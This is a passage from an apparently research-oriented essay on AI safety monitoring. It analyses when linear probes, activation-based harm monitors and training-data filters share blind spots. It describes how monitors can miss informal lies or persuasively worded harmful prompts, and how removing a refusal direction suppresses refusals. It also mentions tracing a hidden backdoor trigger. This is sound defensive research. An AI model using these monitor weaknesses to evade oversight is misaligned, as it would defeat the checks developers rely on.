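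Averages can also reveal failures if the test data differ enough from the training data. Bajwa and Poesio's five probes for high-stakes situations had AUROCs of 0.885 to 0.996 on familiar data, but each AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.28 on real conversations. David and colleagues tested five kinds of probe, some nonlinear. When they held out whole datasets from training, AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, even without typing mistakes.

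So the choice of test data often matters more than the averaging. The third premise is strongest for kinds of input that no test set contains, but nonlinear tools have the same problem with those inputs.

### One quantity behind several tools

If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous cases and their misses are independent, both miss only 1% of the cases, but if they miss the same cases, the second monitor catches no additional ones.

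Tools are more likely to share errors when they approximate the same quantity. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) give an example from filtering training data in *Concept Influence*. An ordinary influence function traces one answer back to the training data, and often picks out examples that merely share words with it. Concept Influence instead estimates how each training example changes the strength of a concept, such as malice, represented by a direction v in the activations.

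Let J be the matrix of rates at which the activation on a test prompt changes with the weights, and J_m the same matrix for training example m. Let u be the direction in which training on m pushes its own activation, and H the Hessian of the training loss. Leaving out constants,

Concept Influence = vᵀ·J·H⁻¹·J_mᵀ·u

Kowal and colleagues simplify this in four steps:

1. Replace H⁻¹ with the identity matrix, which ignores curvature.
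2. Replace J·J_mᵀ, a form of tangent kernel, with the identity matrix as well. This ignores how learning carries over from one input to another, and leaves v·u.
3. Estimate u as the activation for the training answer minus the activation for the answer the model would have given. The result is a method called projection difference.
4. Leave out the model's own answer. The result is the vector filter, which scores each training example with v·a, as a linear probe does.

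Kowal and colleagues call these simpler methods first-order approximations of Concept Influence, although the first two steps replace matrices rather than cut off a Taylor expansion. On 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, while the simpler methods took 142 (projection difference) and 57 (the vector filter).

To compare the methods, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful. They used each method to rank the examples, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the model. Concept Influence reduced malicious answers the most on all four datasets. Projection-based methods beat ordinary influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice and offensive opinions.

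They did much worse on maths solutions with mistakes, which look nothing like the malicious answers in the test. The vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples, and projection difference became less reliable than influence functions.

This supports the fourth premise for tools that compare activations with the same direction. But the gradient-based methods still worked on the maths data, so a developer who used both types could have caught what the low-compute filters missed. Methods that used v generally correlated more strongly with one another than the two low-compute filters did with influence functions, which suggests that the shared direction matters more than linearity. These correlations cover whole datasets, so they can't show whether the methods miss the same rare examples.

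Filters that need little compute can also work well on real data. On a public collection of conversations, training on the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same capability score as training on all of it, and lowered the score for malicious answers from 2.3 to 0.8. Kowal and colleagues report that another version of their approach found the training data behind a hidden trigger without prior knowledge of the trigger. This is some evidence that such methods don't generally miss rare behaviour.

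### Monitors that follow the model's own decision

A monitor can also share errors with the model it checks. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested 38 ways of detecting harmful prompts from activations, across 15 models. They set each monitor's threshold so it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. Monitoring the activation just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models refused 32%.

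The monitors that improved most on the model's refusals were the ones that followed its refusal decision most closely, so the improvement may not show that the models recognise harm in requests they go on to answer. Some of the gain came from refusals whose wording was not on the researchers' list of refusal phrases. A monitor like this partly measures how close the model is to refusing, so a persuasive prompt that makes the model fully willing to help will also lower the monitor's score.

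A few tokens earlier, at the end of the user's request, the activations were largely independent of the refusal decision. But probes at that position caught fewer harmful prompts than the model refused, and did no better than classifiers trained on the text alone. Small neural networks did about as well as linear probes, so a nonlinear probe would not have solved the problem.

Mishra and colleagues also cite a finding by Karne that guard models and internal monitors flag refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. Karne's explanation is that explicit wording makes both refusals and flags more likely. If so, very different tools, linear or not, could miss the same politely worded request.

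### Directions the model doesn't use

Researchers often validate a direction by showing that it detects a behaviour and that adding it produces more of that behaviour. In 2026, an independent researcher proposed also checking necessity by removing the activation's whole component along the direction and testing whether the behaviour stops. If the behaviour continues unchanged, the model may not have been using that direction. Researchers had already used this kind of removal by 2024 to stop models refusing requests, and Angell and colleagues used a weaker form to draw more harmful answers.

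Suppose a model lies when the first coordinate of its activation is high. The lies in the training examples are also formal, which raises the second coordinate. If honest examples average (0, 0) and lies average (1, 10), the difference between the averages mostly represents formality. This difference detects these lies, and adding it to an honest activation makes the model lie.

An informal lie has the activation (1, 0). Its score along the direction is only about 0.1, compared with 10 for a formal lie, so a monitor would probably miss it. Removing the direction leaves (0.99, −0.10), so the model still lies. Detection and removal fail on the same unusual lie because they use the same direction. A necessity check that included only formal lies would not reveal the failure of removal, because removal works on formal lies.

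In experiments on four families of open models, some directions could be used to detect and steer refusal or sycophancy but failed the necessity check. Removing one of them made refusal slightly more common. For some models, a direction found by another method passed. A failed check isn't conclusive, since later layers may restore the information that the check removes.

Steering tests can also give conflicting results. When Bajwa and Poesio steered towards deception, the model became more likely to judge a new transcript deceptive, but its own replies hardly changed. For sycophancy, one vector at the same strength made the model's replies far more sycophantic but made it less likely to call a transcript sycophantic.

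### Cheap screens followed by exact checks

A linear tool doesn't have to be accurate if a better method checks its results. On the name-identification task in GPT-2, Zhang and Wang corrected only the attribution estimates that their reliability score flagged. This gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every estimate, with 28% of the computation.

Screening can also help find rare cases. Suppose that 100 of a million prompts are dangerous, and a developer has enough compute to check only 10,000 of them exactly. A random sample of that size would contain about one dangerous prompt. If a linear screen that takes little compute ranks half of the dangerous prompts in its top 1%, the developer would find 50 by checking that 1%.

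But the exact check covers only the cases that the screen flags, so the other 50 dangerous prompts remain among the 990,000 that nobody examines. A nonlinear screen has the same weakness, since any prompt it misses also goes unchecked. The exact check removes false alarms, so every alarm that reaches the developer is correct, which can make the whole system seem more reliable than it is.

The flagged cases also give little information about the rest, as Zhang and colleagues found with attribution estimates, so a developer can also check a random sample of the prompts that a safety monitor didn't flag. This will find common failures but usually miss rare ones. In the example, a random 1,000 of the 990,000 unflagged prompts would include at least one of the 50 dangerous ones only about 5% of the time. If n random checks find no dangerous prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about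 3/n at 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million checks.

A second screen helps most if it misses different cases from the first. A probe and a monitor that reads the agent's actions are probably a better pair than two probes with similar directions. A developer can also send unusual inputs, such as those far from the probe's training data, straight to the exact check whatever their score. This covers some of the inputs on which the screen is least reliable, but not dangerous inputs that look ordinary and score low on every screen.
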